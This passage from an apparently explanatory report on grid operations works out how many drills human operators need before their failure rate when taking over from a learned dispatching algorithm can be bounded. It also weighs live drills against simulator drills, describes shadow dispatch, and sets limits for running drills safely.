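If one takeover in 20 failed, a company would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing 30 drills without a failure. It needs about 300 drills without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

One failure in 30 drills raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 15%. To show a rate below 10%, the company would have needed 46 drills with no more than one failure. It must also fix the number of drills in advance, because if it keeps drilling until the figures look good, it may pass by luck.

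The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real takeovers. Thirty repetitions of the same scenario mostly show that operators have learned that scenario. An average across crews can also hide a weak one. If five crews do six drills each, a crew that fails one takeover in five has a 26% chance of passing all six.

Five crews that each drill once a month complete 60 drills a year. They reach 30 after six months but need five years to reach 300, and by then the company will probably have retrained the learned dispatcher several times, so the early drills would have tested software that is no longer in use. If each crew instead spends one day a month in a simulator and does five takeovers that day, the five crews reach 300 in a year.

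The warning software can go through far more tests than the operators because its tests can run unattended. A computer can feed it 3,000 corrupted forecasts overnight. If the software catches them all, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 0.1%. The operators' reliability in a takeover will remain much less certain.

### Live drills and simulators

Drills on a live grid cost money and can cause the disturbances they are meant to prepare for. At the $15,000 an hour assumed earlier for manual dispatch, 30 one-hour drills cost $450,000 and 300 cost $4.5 million. If each live drill had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious disturbance, 300 drills would have a 26% chance of causing at least one. Using live drills to prove a failure rate below 1% could therefore be more dangerous than accepting some uncertainty about the rate.

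Crews should practise handling corrupted forecasts, silent failures and overloaded lines in a simulator, because nobody should create these conditions on purpose in a grid that serves customers. A simulator also lets trainers test every crew on the same storm. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. Those effects usually matter in dispatch, because a test in which a simulated plant reaches its new output instantly would overstate how fast the operators are.

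Operators in a simulator drill expect something to go wrong, so they are likely to notice a silent failure sooner than they would on an ordinary shift. If engineers trained the learned dispatcher in the same simulator, it may also perform better there than on the real grid. The company can check the simulator by replaying past disturbances in it and comparing the results with the recorded frequency and line flows.

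Only live checks can show whether the backup telephones work, the printed lists are correct and the plants follow spoken orders. Most of these checks carry little risk. Staff can call every company on the backup line without changing any plant's output. Operators can also do *shadow dispatch*, in which they calculate base points from the offline data while the algorithm runs the grid, then compare their results with the algorithm's.

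Drills in which operators dispatch a few live plants should be held in mild weather and stop at a limit agreed beforehand, such as when regulation reserve has moved 100 MW in one direction. The shift supervisor has to know about the drill, even if the operators don't, so that someone can tell a planned disturbance from a real one.
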